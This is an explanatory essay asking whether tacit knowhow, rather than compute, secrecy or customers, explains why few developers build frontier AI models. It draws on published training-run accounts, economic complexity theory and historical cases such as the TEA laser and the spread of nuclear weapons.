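# Does Tacit Knowhow Explain Why Few Developers Build Frontier AI, and How Fast Others Catch Up?

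## What frontier AI development requires, and the rival explanations for its concentration

A large language model is a program that generates text and code by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights through training, in which the model predicts its way through trillions of tokens and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to slightly reduce the model's errors on that batch. Many organisations train models this way, but only a few, the frontier developers, train models that score at or near the highest level measured.

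In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Intelligence Index, an independent firm's composite of many tests, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). By early December, all of the index's top ten models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, according to Qi Ruifeng's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026) ("Why are American models ahead again?"). The best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, was then Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind the closed models by Raschka's count in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

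One possible explanation from economics is that few developers build frontier AI because the scarce input is a learned skill that people cannot simply write down or sell. Whether this applies to AI depends on what the work involves.

### Knowhow and trade secrets

In *The new paradigm of economic complexity*, Balland, Broekel and colleagues (2022) divide productive knowledge into three forms: knowledge in tools and materials, knowledge in codes (formulas, algorithms and manuals), and knowledge in people's brains. The third form is very hard to pass on because those who have it often do not know exactly what they are doing when they use it. Their examples are riding a bicycle and guessing someone's intentions from their face.

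The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) explains that instructions are never complete, and that readers need tacit knowledge to interpret them and apply them to messy situations. Knowhow, then, is ability that people and teams cannot fully write down and that others acquire mainly through practice or close contact with more experienced people. It is hard to trade because no contract can specify exactly what the seller must hand over.

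A trade secret differs from tacit knowhow because its owner could write it down, and often has, but withholds it. A leaked document can therefore reveal a trade secret, but it doesn't pass on knowhow. In spring 2026 some of Anthropic's source code became public, and anyone who read it could learn of a subroutine the company used to poison models that tried to copy its product. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, mentions this leak in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), his testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress. He also describes the opposite case, extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on computer chips. A thief with the full designs would still struggle to build one, and keeping it running takes decades of experience, which teams of engineers carry in their heads.

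Tacit knowledge can become explicit. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) presents models that infer patterns from experts' past decisions and turn them into steps a novice can follow. Lohn warns that companies are now writing down their institutional knowledge so that AI agents can use it, which also exposes more of it to theft.

### How developers build a frontier model

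Frontier developers publish little about how their own training runs went, so the fullest accounts come from developers somewhat behind them. Two are especially detailed. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models, the largest with 375 billion weights. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, a company that specialises in open models, trained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights.

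The work starts with data. Four of the K2 models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text, with synthetic text making up nearly half the total. This stage requires storage and processors. Much of the raw text is public, as are many methods for cleaning it, but developers tend to withhold their data pipelines, which *K2-Horizon* calls "the part of model development that open releases most rarely disclose". Developers must also judge which data to keep, and intuition is a poor guide. Hugging Face points out that training on scientific papers can make small models worse, even though one would expect the papers to be excellent training material. The K2 Team left most of its synthetic mathematics unchecked because it reasoned that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of sound steps.

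Before committing to a large training run, a developer tests its choices on small ones. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face reports that experiments and debugging used more than 160,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that does the training), over half as many as the final run. Published papers supply architectures to start from and formulas for extrapolating from small models to large ones, but they seldom report failures. "Those reports only show what worked," Hugging Face writes in its training playbook, and a developer can keep its list of what did not work from competitors. The skill lies in choosing which experiments are worth the computing time and in knowing when a small result will mislead. The K2 Team found that the data mix that did best in runs with 1.5 billion weights was projected to be the worst of three at 32 billion. This is limited evidence for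 tacit knowhow, because the team caught the error with a written method, the fitted scaling law, and the projected difference between the best and worst mixes was only about two points on the benchmark average.

The next stage is pre-training, the long run that uses most of the compute. The developer splits the model and its data across hundreds or thousands of chips, which must exchange results constantly. Hardware fails often at this scale. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a job on about 32,000 GPUs, with hardware causing 78% of them. With eight chips to a server, as in the K2 Team's cluster, that would be about nine interruptions a day. Automation handled many of these, and the developer built an internal tool to find servers that occasionally compute wrong answers without crashing. Developers have already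 turned much of their past experience with this stage into software, some of it open and some private.

Software does not handle every problem in training, as the K2 Team's largest run shows. Near step 199,555, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. An automatic monitor restarts the run from the last saved copy, or checkpoint, when the loss stays above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and exceeds 1.2 in at least one of them. It did so here, but the loss jumped again at almost the same step. Of six restarted attempts that reached step 199,538, five failed there. The run got past this point only after going back much further, to step 196,000. The problem then reappeared around step 200,520, where the run resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times before a return to step 200,000 cleared it.

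The team deliberately let the monitor loop like this, because repeated failure at one step alerts an engineer, "who then decides how far to roll back". The published rules give no threshold for that decision. An inexperienced team could probably have got through by trying one checkpoint after another, but it would have wasted more chip time. Knowhow of this sort often saves compute and months of work, but that does not make it indispensable.

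After a trillion tokens of training, SmolLM3 was performing worse than its developers expected. They eventually traced the problem to a mistake in how they had split the model across chips, which gave every chip in a group the same random seed when each needed its own. Fixing this took a one-line change and a complete restart of training. Anyone can now copy that line, but nobody can learn from it how to tell, a trillion tokens into a run, that the scores should be higher.

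Some faults appear only at large scale. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the company Lablup on a run with 504 GPUs, describes a storage bottleneck that appeared across 60 servers but never in tests on two to four. According to the report, no single team could have isolated the problem, so the knowledge needed to find it was spread across several groups rather than held by any one person.

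After pre-training, the developer trains the model on narrower material, then on worked demonstrations, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker or a person scores the results, and training favours whatever scored well. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model this way, for areas such as search, tool use and scientific reasoning, and then merged them. The algorithms are published, and the equipment now includes simulated offices, browsers and coding environments. Closed developers keep private their task collections, their scoring rules and what they learn from their users. Recipes transfer poorly even within one team. Applying the K2 Team's mathematics recipe to a late checkpoint of its smallest model made the outputs lose their variety, and the team had to alternate mathematics with coding instead.

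Developers test the model throughout. Many benchmarks and much of the software for running them are public, though some testers withhold questions so that developers cannot train on them. The hard part is deciding what a bad score means and whether it is a reason to stop an expensive run. At one checkpoint, a K2 model with 3.7 billion weights had dropped about 28 percentage points on a test of general knowledge while its loss looked normal, but the score had recovered by the next checkpoint.

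### Why so few developers reach the frontier

Money is the simplest explanation. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, requires chips, buildings and electricity on a scale that few can finance. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes most of the differences in performance at the frontier to training compute. If compute and capital were the full explanation, a rival that obtained the same chips would catch up about as soon as its training run finished.

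If secrecy were the obstacle, a leak, a published paper or one talkative employee could close the gap for everybody, quickly and at little cost. If knowhow is the obstacle, a newcomer with both the chips and the leaked documents would still need time, or would need to hire people who had done the work before. Hugging Face leans towards the knowhow explanation. In its playbook, it calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and expects teams that train a model every quarter to improve much faster than teams that train one a year. It also estimates that two or three people could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. This suggests that a few good hires could carry much of the knowhow, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is spread over vast organisations. But the estimate is for a model well behind today's frontier, and it covers only pre-training.

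Customers may also help explain the concentration. Balland and colleagues describe how Google came to dominate internet search because slightly better predictions brought more users, whose data improved the predictions further. Something similar may be starting in AI. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) singles out reinforcement learning directly on user feedback as a technique that could give closed developers a clear lead over open-weight ones, and argues that revenue is what attracts further investment. On this account, a rival could have the chips, documents and experts but still lack the users. Qi adds a newer loop, in which the leaders use their strongest models to speed up their own research, but concedes that the evidence does not yet show a lasting gap in the pace of development.

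These explanations are hard to separate because the inputs depend on one another. Balland and colleagues call tools, codes and knowhow very strong complements in the short run, just as a driver needs a car, the rules of the road and the ability to drive, and cannot manage with only two of them. Hugging Face describes someone who gets a hundred top-end chips for three months, picks a model size more or less arbitrarily and starts training. Six months later the budget is spent and nobody uses the model. A large stock of compute may be worth very little to an owner who does not know how to use it.

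Knowhow also depends on compute. Engineers learn to manage large runs by doing it, and a team with only four servers would never have encountered Lablup's storage fault. Because more compute gives developers practice as well as better performance, finding that the best models used the most compute does not show that knowhow was unimportant. The "secret sauce" that Mertens and colleagues estimate for each developer does not help much either, because it includes private fine-tuning methods, good datasets and "engineering excellence". A large estimate could therefore reflect well-kept secrets or skilled people.

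### Using, possessing and building

It also matters what is supposed to be spreading. Most people only use a model through the developer's servers, for as long as the developer allows it. In April 2026 Anthropic had not released its Mythos model to the general public, and Lohn said China would have to steal it to find out what it could do.

Possessing a model means having its weights, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run or modify the model without permission. The weights of the K2 Team's largest model take up 758 gigabytes, which fits on a single ordinary drive. But the weights provide rather little of the ability to build the next model. The K2 Team observes that open-weight developers rarely release the data, intermediate states or decisions behind their models. Someone who stole today's best weights would have an excellent model, but it would be dated within a year or so.

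People at one level can move up to the next. A user can distill a model by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Someone who has a good open-weight model can start from its design, as Moonshot did when it based Kimi K2 on the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, and so benefit from years of other people's trial and error.

Easy access to existing models also gives organisations less reason to train their own. Hugging Face opens its training guide by telling readers that they probably should not train a model, because an existing one, perhaps with some adjustment, will usually meet their needs. Some organisations that could train a strong model have presumably taken that advice, so the small number of frontier developers is only a rough guide to how many organisations could become one.

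## What economic complexity theory says about knowhow, and what it predicts for AI

Development economists have the same difficulty with countries, because they can see what a country makes but not what it could make. Economic complexity theory, which Ricardo Hausmann, César Hidalgo and their colleagues began to develop around 2006, tries to infer what a country could make from what it makes now. Textbooks and patents are open to almost everyone, yet few countries can make a jet engine. Their book *The Atlas of Economic Complexity* (2013) argues that countries would catch up with frontier technologies very quickly if all knowledge passed easily through texts and conversation, and it attributes the slow pace to tacit knowledge.

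The evidence for this is indirect. *Innovation Policies Under Economic Complexity* (Chacua, Gadgin Matha and colleagues, 2024) compares developing countries with the United States in 1990 and 2019. Schooling, life expectancy and investment moved closer to American levels, but income per head and productivity did not converge to the same extent. Productivity here is a residual, the part of income that labour and capital don't explain. Low productivity could therefore reflect poor institutions or poor data as easily as missing knowhow. The "secret sauce" that Mertens and colleagues estimate for AI developers has the same weakness.

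### Personbytes, teams and related products

Chacua and colleagues, like Balland and colleagues, say that knowledge is held in tools, codes and brains. Each brain can hold only a limited amount, which Hausmann and Hidalgo call a personbyte. Hausmann and colleagues point out that American undergraduate degrees have taken four years for centuries, even though knowledge has grown enormously. Universities added subjects instead of making degrees longer. Making a product that needs 100 personbytes therefore takes at least 100 people who know different things, working in one organisation or across a network of organisations.

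Personbytes are hard to count, and a product needs fewer of them as tools and documents take over parts of the work. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people could now pre-train a model like Llama 3. By that estimate, the job would take two or three personbytes, but only because software and published recipes now supply much of the other knowhow it requires.

The theory's other basic term is capability, which Hausmann and colleagues use for a coherent chunk of knowledge that lets a person, an organisation or a network of organisations perform some function. A shirt maker needs people who can design, cut, sew, brand, finance and distribute. It can import fabric and so benefit from other people's knowledge of looms, but some of the people it needs must be close to where it makes the shirts. Chips play the same role in AI development as fabric does in shirt making. A developer that buys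 them benefits from decades of chipmaking experience without having any of its own.

Chacua and colleagues compare capabilities to Scrabble letters and products to words. A place with more letters can spell more and longer words, and fewer places can spell the long ones. Acquiring a new capability is a chicken-and-egg problem, because people become experienced watchmakers only in places that make watches, but nobody opens a watch factory where there are no watchmakers. A product that requires four missing capabilities poses four such problems. Countries therefore tend to move into products that mostly use capabilities they already have, a tendency called the principle of relatedness.

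### Measuring capabilities through exports

Nobody has a list of the letters, so researchers work backwards from the words. They first compare a product's share of a country's exports with its share of world exports. If cars make up 10% of one country's exports and 5% of the world's, the ratio is 2, and any ratio of at least 1 counts as specialisation. Doing this for every country and product gives a table, the country-product matrix, with a 1 for each specialisation and a 0 everywhere else.

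Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues (2007), in *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations*, used export data to map which products are related. They measured the proximity of two products by dividing the number of countries that specialise in both by the number that specialise in the more widespread one. If 20 countries specialise in shirts, 25 in trousers and 15 in both, the proximity is 15/25, or 0.6. The reasoning is that countries often export two products together because the two need similar capabilities.

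Density then measures how close a country is to a product it does not yet specialise in:

density = (sum of the product's proximities to everything the country specialises in) ÷ (sum of its proximities to all other products)

Density runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a product has only three neighbours, with proximities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A country that specialises in just the first has a density of 0.6 around the product, and one that specialises in the other two has a density of 0.4.

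The Economic Complexity Index (ECI), which Hidalgo and Hausmann (2009) introduced in *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity*, summarises a whole economy in one number. A country's score is proportional to the average score of the products it specialises in, and a product's score is the average score of the countries that specialise in it. This sounds circular, but the two conditions together have definite solutions. Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025), in *The Theory of Economic Complexity*, work through a world with five countries, six products and a single capability that countries are more or less likely to have:

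| Country | Chance of having the capability | Specialises in the three easy products | Specialises in the three demanding products | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | High | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | Average | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | Low | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| E | Low | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A and B also make the easy products, but these are a smaller part of their exports than of the world's, so they count as 0 for A and B. We can check the scores by averaging them over the countries that make each product. Each demanding product gets the mean of A, B and C, which is 2/3, and each easy product gets −2/3. Averaging back over each country's products gives 2/3 for A and B, 0 for C, and −2/3 for D and E. Each country's score is now 2/3 of its original value, so the proportions have not changed. A set of scores with this property is an eigenvector of the averaging procedure. Giving every country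 the same score also satisfies the conditions but can't rank them, so the index uses the next solution, the second eigenvector.

A simple count of products would rank Country C first, because it specialises in more products than any other country, but the index correctly ranks it in the middle.

Hidalgo and Hausmann found that their complexity measures correlate with national income, and that countries whose complexity is high for their income tend to grow faster afterwards. Chacua and Hartog (2026), in *Complexity*, give China, Vietnam and Poland in the early 2000s as examples. In the 2024 ranking they include, the top five are Japan, Switzerland, Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore. The United States, home of the three companies with the best AI models, is not among them. The growth result is good evidence that export patterns contain information that income figures don't, but that information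 could concern knowhow, institutions or something else.

### Why a single weak capability can matter so much

Hidalgo and Stojkoski derive the index from an explicit production function, a formula for how much a place can produce given its capabilities. Suppose an activity needs a certain capability with probability q, and a place has it with probability r. The place is in trouble only if the activity needs the capability and the place lacks it, which has probability q(1 − r). The chance that this capability causes no trouble is therefore 1 − q(1 − r). Because a single failure can spoil the product, the model multiplies these chances together for all n capabilities:

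output = A × [1 − q₁(1 − r₁)] × [1 − q₂(1 − r₂)] × … × [1 − qₙ(1 − rₙ)]

A is a constant that sets the scale. If the activity is certain to need every capability, each q is 1 and each bracket equals r. The formula is then the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The physicist William Shockley used the same multiplication in 1957 to explain why some researchers are so much more productive than others.

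If a product needs 20 capabilities and an organisation has each with probability 0.9, its chance of having all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. At 0.98 for each, the chance is about 67%, so a small difference in every capability makes a more than fivefold difference in the result. If the weaker organisation were certain to have one of the 20, its chance would rise only to about 14%.

Suppose that one capability is compute. A newcomer at 0.9 on everything raises its chance of success by less than two percentage points if it makes its compute perfect. A developer with the same compute but 0.98 on the other 19 capabilities gains about seven points from the same improvement. Compute helps most when a developer already has the other capabilities, which gives one reason for compute and knowhow to concentrate in the same few companies. But a team at 0.98 on everything else has only about a 7% chance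 if its compute is at 0.1. The formula doesn't single out knowhow as the scarce input, so that conclusion needs the further claim that the other inputs are for sale.

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows whether frontier AI needs 20 capabilities or 2,000. The multiplication also assumes that capabilities are independent, but an experienced team tends to bring many at once.

A more serious doubt is that the inputs to AI development may be less strictly complementary than those in the O-ring case, where no amount of one capability makes up for lacking another. As the K2 Team's failing run showed, an AI developer can sometimes make up for missing knowhow with extra compute, and to that extent the formula overstates how much missing knowhow holds a developer back.

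### When followers catch up

The production function describes places at one moment. Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025), in *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity*, add learning by doing: a place builds up a capability by producing things that use it, and it learns more slowly as it nears the maximum. In the simplest version, with one capability, the speed of learning is

speed = γ × (1 − r) × (1 − q + qr)

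where q is now the average requirement across activities and γ is the rate at which producers turn output into learning. The first bracket is the room left for improvement. The second is output, and therefore practice.

When q is below 1/2, places with none of the capability learn fastest, and everyone converges. When q is above 1/2, the fastest learner is a place that already has some of the capability, at r = 1 − 1/(2q). With q at 0.9 and γ at 1, a complete beginner learns at a speed of 0.10, a place at r = 0.5 at about 0.28, and a leader at r = 0.9 at about 0.09. The halfway place therefore closes in on the leader, while the beginner falls further behind the halfway place. If q is 1, the beginner produces nothing and so never starts learning.

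In this version, beginners can produce a little without the capability at any lower q. But when Hidalgo and Stojkoski estimated how strongly a missing capability holds back output in international trade, US metropolitan areas and Brazilian regions, all three estimates fit a stricter model, in which lacking a required capability altogether means no output. Under that model, beginners need outside help to start, such as the arrival of someone who has done the work before.

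In all three datasets, the three economies growing fastest in an activity tend to be more complex when the activity is more complex, as the theory predicts. But the theory's fitted curve explains only 16% of the variation in the trade data, 31% in the US data and 40% in the Brazilian data, and the best simple curve not based on the theory fits slightly better in each. These results support the direction of the effect well, but not the theory's particular formula.

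Relatedness also has the expected effect, which is stronger for complex activities and generally weaker in complex economies. But once the statistical model includes how far an economy already specialises in an activity, adding relatedness and its interactions raises the explained share of the variation in the trade data only from 70.7% to 70.9%. An economy's current specialisation in an activity therefore predicts its specialisation five years later far better than relatedness does.

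Catching up can become easier again if an activity comes to require less capability. Making a short film in 1950 took a rare camera and an editing room, and now it takes only a phone. In the model, this is a fall in q, which immediately lets places with little of the capability produce more. Open-source training software has probably also lowered q for pre-training a language model of 2024 quality. But frontier developers keep adding work that nobody has yet turned into software.

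### What exports of AI-enabling goods show

Among these works, only *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory directly to AI, and it covers hardware and other goods. It takes 103 products from a World Trade Organization list of equipment, components and materials that AI systems use, such as memory chips and optical instruments for inspecting semiconductors. It follows exports from 2007 to 2023 and calculates two scores for each country. The first adds up the complexity of the listed goods in which the country already specialises. The second, the country's potential, multiplies the density of each remaining good by its complexity and averages the results. Both scores are standardised so that the average country scores 0.

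| Economy, 2023 | Listed goods in which it specialises | Complexity score | Potential score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 64 | 4.00 | 1.52 |
| China | 66 | 3.67 | 4.14 |
| Germany | 61 | 3.54 | 3.38 |
| United States | 53 | 2.99 | 1.92 |
| Taiwan | 52 | 2.98 | 0.84 |
| Italy | 35 | 1.64 | 3.44 |

Japan leads on complexity because its goods are somewhat more complex on average than China's. But accounting for the complexity of goods adds little overall, since the unstandardised score has a 0.997 correlation with a plain count of goods.

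To test whether potential predicts later changes, Moon and colleagues compared 141 economies' averages for 2007–2011 with their averages for 2019–2023. In countries that started with more potential, these goods' share of exports rose more, and chance alone would produce an association this strong only about 1% of the time. The associations with the complexity score and the number of specialisations were also positive, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The number of specialisations is the outcome closest to the theory's claim that countries enter related products, so the results support that claim only weakly. Moon and colleagues also estimated and assessed the relationship on the same data, without testing it on later years.

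For frontier AI, the study's larger limitation is what it measures. Many of the goods it counts have uses unrelated to AI, and it leaves out model performance, software, services and access to computing. Japan leads the table but has no model in the world's top ten. This is consistent with the theory, because a developer in California can buy Japanese equipment, or chips that other firms made with it. But it means a country's strength in AI hardware is a poor guide to whether it can build models.

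### Five predictions for frontier AI

The theory is about places, but it has consequences for AI developers if they resemble its countries.

If the knowhow explanation is right, a newcomer with plenty of compute but no experienced staff should fall short of the frontier. Hidalgo describes a similar failure in an interview, Thought Economics' *César Hidalgo on The Laws of Knowledge*. Ecuador planned a new city of knowledge, Yachay, that would excel in biotechnology, AI, robotics and aeronautics all at once, and budgeted for buildings and salaries in a remote place without bringing in established teams. A fair test in AI needs an entrant with as much compute as the leaders, because one with less could fail for lack of chips alone. If such an entrant reached the frontier in its first year with people who had never trained a large model, that would be strong evidence against the knowhow explanation.

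The theory also predicts that ability moves with people. Hidalgo remarks that the merchant who backed an early American cotton mill could not have built another one elsewhere, but the apprentices who worked there could have. He thinks teams hold knowledge, so a group that moves together should bring more of it than the same number of strangers hired one by one. Departing staff also take secrets with them, so it is hard to tell whether knowhow or secrecy explains what a new employer gains. Cases where the employer already had the documents and the hires still made a large difference are better evidence for knowhow.

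When a developer publishes its methods, others should close only part of the gap. In the production function, good documentation and free software lower q. If they halve it for all 20 capabilities, the weaker organisation's chance rises from 12% to about 36%, and the stronger one's from 67% to about 82%. The ratio between them falls from more than five to a little over two, so the weaker organisation gains a lot but is still well behind. A remaining gap is evidence against the secrecy explanation only if the release included data, code and failed experiments, and most releases include much less.

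A newcomer should need years to catch up. This is the least exact of the predictions, because the theory doesn't set a timescale. γ can take any value, and the "years" come from studies that followed industries for 5 to 20 years. Learning in AI could be much quicker. The prediction applies to beginners, since the dynamic theory predicts that experienced followers will gain on the leaders, so Moonshot's 93-day lag doesn't refute it. Testing it would mean examining how long Moonshot and others took to get that close, and whom they hired on the way. Breaks in training should slow a newcomer down, because knowledge fades when people stop using it. Hidalgo puts the loss at 3% to 6% a month, which compounds to between 31% and 52% a year, and staff turnover makes it worse.

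Finally, the theory predicts that entrants will come from related industries. Chacua and colleagues point to the business groups of Japan and South Korea, which could move whole teams from existing activities into new ones. The industries most plausibly related to frontier AI are internet search, recommendation systems and very large data centres. Companies in these industries are also rich, though, so their success might only show that money matters. Small entrants from related fields provide a better test, especially if they beat better-funded entrants from unrelated ones. Anyone testing the prediction also has to decide in advance which industries count as related, because it is easy to find similarities once the winners are known.

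### Objections to applying the theory to AI

Most of the evidence comes from national exports of goods over decades. Researchers have since extended the methods to patents, scientific papers, occupations and open-source software, but Chacua and Hartog warn that the original assumptions may not hold in new domains. Applying the theory to companies instead of countries is an even bigger step. If knowhow resides in places, the theory might explain why the leading developers are American. It does much less to explain why there are only three of them, when so many other companies recruit from the same labour market.

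Another objection is that economists infer a country's capabilities from its complex exports, then use those capabilities to explain the same exports. Forecasting later growth partly avoids this circularity, but it does not identify the capabilities. Huang and Chen (2025), in *Across Time and (Product) Space*, write that it remains unclear whether a more complex product requires more capabilities, or whether equally complex products require similar ones. They also note that the complexity index can be read mathematically as a way of sorting countries into groups with similar exports.

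Hidalgo and Stojkoski partly answer this with simulations in which they know every country's capabilities. The index tracks a country's average level of capability well until random variation makes up more than about 65% of the pattern. It therefore works when a country that is strong in one capability tends to be strong in others, which no one can check directly for real economies.

The definition of a capability is also very broad. A capability may be a skill, an institution, a norm or even an oil refinery, as long as it is specific to certain activities. A cluster of AI chips would therefore count, so evidence that capabilities limit who can build frontier models would not favour knowhow over compute as the explanation. The theory helps to tell the two apart only when combined with evidence on what money can buy. Chips are normally for sale, but export controls can make them non-tradable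 for some buyers.

The number of people involved may matter most. The formula for a whole economy assumes that each activity contains many similar firms, so that luck averages out. Frontier AI has only three leading developers, so one good hire or one bad decision might change the ranking. A small workforce is also easier to move. Hidalgo recounts how the ironmaster John Hughes took about 100 people and their equipment to the Russian Empire in seven ships to found the ironworks that became Donetsk. If a few hundred people can build a frontier model, a rich enough rival could hire many of them. Their knowhow would still be tacit, but it would be tradable enough that it would hardly protect the leaders for long. But a group hired from several companies may not be able to do what its members could do in their old teams.

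The theory also works best when products change slowly. Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues could treat their map of related products as fixed because it changed much more slowly than countries' positions on it. Methods for building AI models can change within a year, and Hidalgo and Stojkoski's model leaves out changes in the number of capabilities. If new methods make old experience worthless, newcomers should benefit because they have less to unlearn. But the incumbents' lead should grow if each new method builds on the last, as reinforcement learning builds on a well-trained base model.

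## How earlier technologies spread when documents were not enough

Export figures can be evidence that knowhow matters, but they don't record it passing from one person to another. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins came closer to observing this by tracking one device as it spread between laboratories.

### The TEA laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports interviews at all seven, and at the North American laboratories from which the technique reached Britain.

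Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, by visiting, telephoning or exchanging staff. In four of the twelve such transfers Collins traced, somebody worked at the other laboratory for a while. The teacher also needed practical experience. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser failed.

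In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins gives an example of what the documents left out. A builder working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, leaving the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited a working laser would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

Often the experts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do this never managed to make them. Two others made electrodes that worked, one by filing the shapes roughly from templates and the other, an American group, by using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

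In these examples, which are often taken as evidence of tacit knowledge, the builders lacked not only skill but also information that nobody had yet recognised as important. Points such as "keep the wire short" and "a banister rail will do" are easy to write down once somebody has noticed them, and they can quickly become codified knowledge if people share them.

Some of the knowhow was also secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always shows that you have done something but never enables anyone else to do it. Another scientist said he told visitors the truth, but not the whole truth. The written sources therefore failed partly because scientists chose to leave things out.

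Collins warns that the field he studied was new and experimental, which suited his argument unusually well. His evidence is also limited because most builders could telephone an expert and so had little reason to persist with documents alone. The study is good evidence that contact with experts helps, but learning through contact can be quick, since several laboratories had learned the technique within eighteen months of the first news.

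Where contact is difficult, the delay can be much longer. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Western laboratories failed to repeat them for about twenty years, until the summer of 1999. Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for at least part of the delay.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

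MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue, in a study reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), that the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons can be lost, although many people assume that it cannot be destroyed and that the weapons are therefore permanent. If nobody designed or built a weapon for perhaps two generations, the people with practical experience would die without passing it on. A state that still had all the documents would then have to reinvent much of the work.

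Their first piece of evidence is the growth of the original project. The 1942 plan for the Los Alamos laboratory allowed for about 40 scientists, assistants and secretaries, because the physicists thought that designing a bomb would be fairly easy once they had the uranium or plutonium. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. This shows how much engineering remained after the physics was understood. It is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because in 1942 nobody had done the engineering, so nobody could have written it down.

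MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories are more direct evidence. The staff said a new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One of them had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and could not. Even with computer programs of up to a million lines, designers thought a prediction of explosive power was "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured value.

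Many of these designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to say that computers could not replace experience. But colleagues who supported a ban agreed that tacit knowledge mattered, and so did the computing specialists. An earlier three-year testing moratorium, which began in 1958, also supports the designers' view. During it, some senior staff left and those who remained came to trust their computer programs more. A later test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons.

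The third kind of evidence is how long other countries took. The dates below are from MacKenzie and Spinardi, and several are approximate.

| Country | Programme began | First atomic bomb | Years taken | Further years to a hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 8 |
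| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 3 |
| India | 1964 | 1974 | 10 | none known by 1995 |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | none known by 1995 |

Every country that built an atomic bomb after the United States took longer than it had, though later builders should have been faster if documents were enough. But three of the four countries that followed the United States in building hydrogen bombs moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs more quickly than it had. The designers also said they understood the physics of the hydrogen stage better than that of the atomic stage, so written knowledge may have helped more there.

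The Soviet and British programmes both started by trying to copy the same American bomb. The Soviet team had a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and one Soviet physicist recalled finding about 10,000 pages of secret reports, mostly American, in the intelligence service's safes, according to the forum post *Notes on Dark Sun* (undated). But nobody on the team had worked on the American project. Britain had more than twenty people who had been at Los Alamos, and they wrote a working manual from memory.

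Britain nevertheless took a year longer. Its veterans had not seen every part of the work, and none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. Stalin also gave his programme top priority, while the British one had to compete with other government bodies for skilled staff. Britain's experienced people did not make up for its fewer resources. These dates include the time spent producing the uranium or plutonium, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, so they can't show how long the design work alone would have taken.

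Pakistan is a somewhat cleaner test. According to American officials, China gave it a proven bomb design, but Pakistan still took several years to master implosion, the technique of crushing the bomb's core with precisely shaped explosives. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to Los Alamos's documents but few experienced staff, and its first two bombs failed in 1953. Inexperience may not be the only reason, because Livermore had deliberately chosen a new design instead of copying a proven one.

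### Why later nuclear programmes struggled

Countries that started nuclear weapons projects later took longer and succeeded less often, even though far more information and equipment had become available. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, counts seven countries that started dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and they took about 17 years.

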